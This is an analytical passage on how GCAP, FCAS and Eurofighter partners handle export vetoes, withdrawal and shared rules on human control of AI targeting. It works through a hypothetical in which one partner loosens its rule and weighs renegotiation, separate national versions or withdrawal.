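Under older agreements, any partner could typically veto an export. Germany restricted arms sales to Saudi Arabia in October 2018, then decided in January 2024 to allow Eurofighters, according to DW's *Germany makes U-turn on weapons deliveries to Saudi Arabia* (2024). Under the GCAP convention, each government must instead support its partners' exports as far as its laws and direct security interests allow. A government with concerns can start high-level consultations, but the convention doesn't specify what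 happens if these fail.

A separate treaty on defence exports goes further. Its parties may not block sales of jointly produced equipment "on purely political grounds" unless they can cite an effect on their direct interests or national security, according to an official notice quoted in Strong & Herd's *Notice to Exporters 2025/32*. Its members are Germany, France, Spain and, since December 2025, Britain (UK government, *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, 2026). Italy and Japan are not members, so the treaty can't settle a dispute between all three GCAP partners.

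The decision to export an AI weapon is also the partners' best chance to influence how a buyer will use it. Suppose partner B wants to sell the jointly built aircraft to a country that would fly it with no supervisor. Partner A might object, and B might call the objection purely political. They could avoid the argument by agreeing beforehand which settings an exported aircraft may have.

A government that wants to leave GCAP must first consult the others, then give written notice, which normally takes effect after 12 months. It must meet its commitments until then. The terms on money and technology are usually in classified memoranda. Trevor Taylor, a defence procurement researcher, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that these normally oblige a departing country to enable the others to continue, which can mean handing over technology. He added that Britain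 paid tens of millions to leave the Boxer armoured vehicle programme (*The Global Combat Air Programme*, 2024).

### What the programmes have said about AI

The GCAP convention mentions neither AI nor human control. Officials and companies have described AI that would help the pilot handle information, but the three governments don't appear to have published a common rule on when the AI may select or attack a target.

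They have said more about drones. *GCAP fighter jet designers push to keep weapons, drone options open* (Kington, 2025) reports that Group Captain Bill Sanders, who leads the British requirements team, wants the fighter to work with whatever drones are available. The analyst Douglas Barrie expects Britain, Italy and Japan each to own their drones. Each country could then build its own human-control rule into its drones, as with the separate weapons modules described earlier. But if a British pilot could direct a Japanese drone, the two countries would face the handover problem again. Japan has also agreed with the United States to research AI for drones that may fly beside its new fighter, so some of the software could come from a country outside GCAP.

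Supporting every combination would be expensive. Eurofighter's chief executive, Jorge Tamarit-Degenhardt, said the company could not integrate different drones in different configurations for each country at once.

FCAS had a more public discussion, mostly in Germany. Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a forum where engineers, officials, academics and church representatives discussed the responsible use of new technology in the system. Its organisers argued that engineers should build in legal and ethical requirements from the start and keep people responsible for the use of force. Airbus engineers also checked planned uses of AI, including target recognition, against an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. The forum could only advise, and France had its own ethics committee. Neither body seems to have produced a rule on human control shared by France, Germany and Spain.

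### The argument for agreeing on human control first

Several researchers think allies should settle such questions early. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that allies who disagree about their responsibilities for military AI may become less willing to share risks or operate side by side. Lucia Retter of the research organisation RAND Europe told MPs that partners in any joint programme should discuss frankly at the start which points of sovereignty are non-negotiable, and then stick to the result. A would treat approval of every strike as non-negotiable.

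For human control, the argument is that partners should write one rule before they design anything. This assumes that late redesign is expensive, that national rules stay stable long enough to make writing a shared rule worthwhile, and that partners who adopt the same wording will act the same way.

Retter told the Lords that changed requirements can reopen contracts and lead to new negotiations and more delay, and Phillipson called change and delay Eurofighter's two biggest problems. But the National Audit Office attributed only £332 million of Britain's £3.5 billion cost increase to adapting the aircraft to new military needs, and £2.2 billion to inefficient joint arrangements, obligations to partners and difficult technology. On those figures, how partners make decisions may affect cost more than how often they change them. Early decisions can also be wrong. Eurofighter's founders conceived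 it in the Cold War mainly to fight other aircraft, which is partly why it later needed expensive work to attack ground targets.

The cost of a late change to human control depends on what it affects. An engineer could change what the aircraft does when a timer runs out by editing one setting, although testers would then have to repeat many of the trials. Going from one operator to five requires more consoles, trained people and radio capacity. It therefore makes sense for partners to settle questions such as the number of operators early, even if questions such as the timer response stay open.

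The assumption that national rules are stable is weaker. Phillipson said national elections disturbed Eurofighter remarkably little once contracts were in place, but contracts bind governments to pay, not to keep their policies on the use of force. The Pentagon is under orders to revise its directive and review it every year, and Japan says its exclusion of fully autonomous weapons is open to revision. Export policy is only an analogy, but it can change even faster. Germany blocked Eurofighters for Turkey in April 2025 after the arrest of an opposition leader, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Germany blocks Eurofighter jet sale to Turkey amid political concerns*. It approved 40 of them about three months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025).

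Over a long programme, at least one partner is likely to change its rules, even if each partner's rules are fairly stable. Suppose each of three partners has a 5 per cent chance per year of changing its rule in a way that affects the design. Over ten years, the chance that none does is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. The 5 per cent is a guess, but it would have to be much lower for the partners to plan safely on no change.

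The link between wording and behaviour is the weakest of all. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 opinion piece, points out that coalition members often discover their disagreements only once shooting begins. It recommends a shared technical glossary and tests in conditions that resemble coalition operations. The glossary would help if it stopped A and B from using "approval" in two senses, but it wouldn't show whether B's supervisors still examine the pictures after a month of fighting. The partners would learn more by repeating the planted-ambulance trial every year, with an agreed minimum number of ambulances that crews must catch.

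### Building first, or staying different

Retter said in January 2024 that GCAP's leaders meant to fix requirements as late as feasible, to keep the programme flexible. By March the system requirements were final, but she described a design that the partners could upgrade in steps after 2035. Fixing the requirements for human control late also has some appeal, because officials who have watched an operator judge 20 targets on a prototype will have a better idea of whether 15 seconds is enough than officials who have only exchanged drafts.

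In May 2026, Australia, Britain and the United States chose AI-enabled payloads for uncrewed submarines as the first signature project of the technology part of AUKUS. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that the three countries assure software differently and that AI updates may outpace testing. Gerald Mako, who wrote it, wants them to build in common procedures now, including rules for when a system may operate without direct human oversight. He also wants Australia to write its own doctrine defining when a person must intervene. Deliveries are due from 2027, so this work will have to happen while the payloads are being built.

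Building first changes the partners' bargaining positions. After five years, A has spent a great deal and perhaps cancelled its alternatives, so B can ask for a looser rule that A would have refused at the start. The prototype's behaviour may also become the rule because nobody wants to pay to change it.

Some differences may be worth keeping permanently. B's looser rule lets one supervisor cover more targets. A's stricter rule may be why A's parliament funds the aircraft. If the aircraft lost public support after one terrible strike, all three countries would suffer. Keeping both rules also limits the damage if one turns out to be a mistake.

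Japan faces this tension in its alliance with the United States. In a September 2026 analysis of the American-Israeli war with Iran, its defence ministry said American forces had made decisions faster by using AI to select targets and means of attack. A ministry official warned that cooperation with the United States would be difficult if Japanese forces couldn't keep up, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry wants to make maximum use of AI while keeping people involved, and will use its conclusions in a revision of Japan's main security documents due by the end of the year.

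Japan is building its fighter with Britain and Italy through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), but worries about keeping pace with the United States. A rule agreed within GCAP wouldn't settle how fast Japan's main ally expects it to act, which is a good reason to doubt that any group of co-developers can fix one rule for decades. Pressure to act faster is still a poor reason to drop human approval, because a faster decision helps only if it is correct, and much of the time might be saved elsewhere, for example by getting information to the operator sooner.

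On balance, the partners should agree early on anything that is expensive to change, such as consoles, radio capacity, locks and recorders, and on the trials that each country's crews must pass. Each country can set its own rules, provided the partners also agree on what happens when one of those rules changes.

### B loosens its rule in year five

Suppose the invented programme costs €8 billion over ten years, split equally among the partners, who have spent half of it when B elects a new government. B used to require a supervisor with a working veto. The new government wants the aircraft to keep choosing and attacking vehicles for 30 minutes after the radio link fails, inside an area a commander set before launch, and asks the joint company to write the software.

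The new mode conflicts with A's rule, and C has to decide whether setting the area counts as human involvement. If the project has money from the European Defence Fund, its lawyers must also ask whether the new mode still allows human control. If changes to the common software need unanimity, A can block the new mode, but it can't make B restore its old policy. If two votes are enough, C has the deciding vote on the new mode.

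**Renegotiation** could produce a narrower mode that all three countries can tolerate in B's aircraft, perhaps one that attacks only air-defence radars in areas checked for civilians. Suppose each year of talks adds €300 million in delayed work, or €100 million per country. The partners could afford one year, but seven years, as long as the slowest Eurofighter upgrades took, would cost €2.1 billion. That is more than half of what they have left to spend, so they should set a deadline for the talks.

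**A split into national versions** would let B pay for its own release module, at perhaps €500 million including trials. The GCAP convention allows something similar, because its agency can place contracts for one or two countries' requirements as well as joint ones. The important question is whether B also retrains the recognition model, because that would double the number of trials needed. To claim an error rate no higher than 0.1 per cent, the three countries together need about 3,000 error-free trials of a shared model, or 1,000 each. If B leaves with its own model, it needs 3,000 by itself, and A and C need 1,500 each, for a total of 6,000. B should keep the common model if it can, although it may well want a stricter error limit because nobody would be left to catch mistakes.

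A can withdraw without anyone's consent. On terms like GCAP's, it would pay its share for another year, about €267 million. By then it would have spent €1.6 billion without getting an aircraft. If B and C continued with the same plan, each would have to pay about €1.87 billion for the remaining work instead of €1.33 billion.

| Response | Who has to agree | Extra cost in the example | Shared test evidence |
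|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation | All three | €100 million each per year of delay | Survives if the model and its use stay the same |
| Separate version for B | B, plus the others if common software changes | €500 million for B | Survives for common parts; B's share goes if it retrains the model |
| A withdraws | A alone | About €533 million each for B and C | Depends on what A must hand over |

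The separate version is usually the best of these because the country that changed its policy pays for the change, and A's aircraft never contain the new mode. A would still have to keep its engineers off that work if its law forbids them to assist. The founding agreement could require a country to give six months' notice of a planned change, give the others another six months to negotiate, and then allow the country to build its own version at its own expense.

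B could object that the same clause should apply when a partner tightens its rule. If A joined a treaty that banned the veto mode, A would have to pay for whatever its new obligations required, which might discourage it from joining. The partners could reduce this deterrent by charging only for new equipment and trials, not for the policy change itself.

Withdrawal has a further problem if A supplied the recognition model. A duty to help the others continue, of the kind Taylor described, might oblige A to hand over the model for the use that made it leave. But A could ground B's and C's aircraft if it were free to take the model away at once. A workable exit clause would let B and C keep using the model in the modes A had already accepted, but not in the new one. It would also give them A's test data and a fixed period, perhaps two years, to train a replacement.
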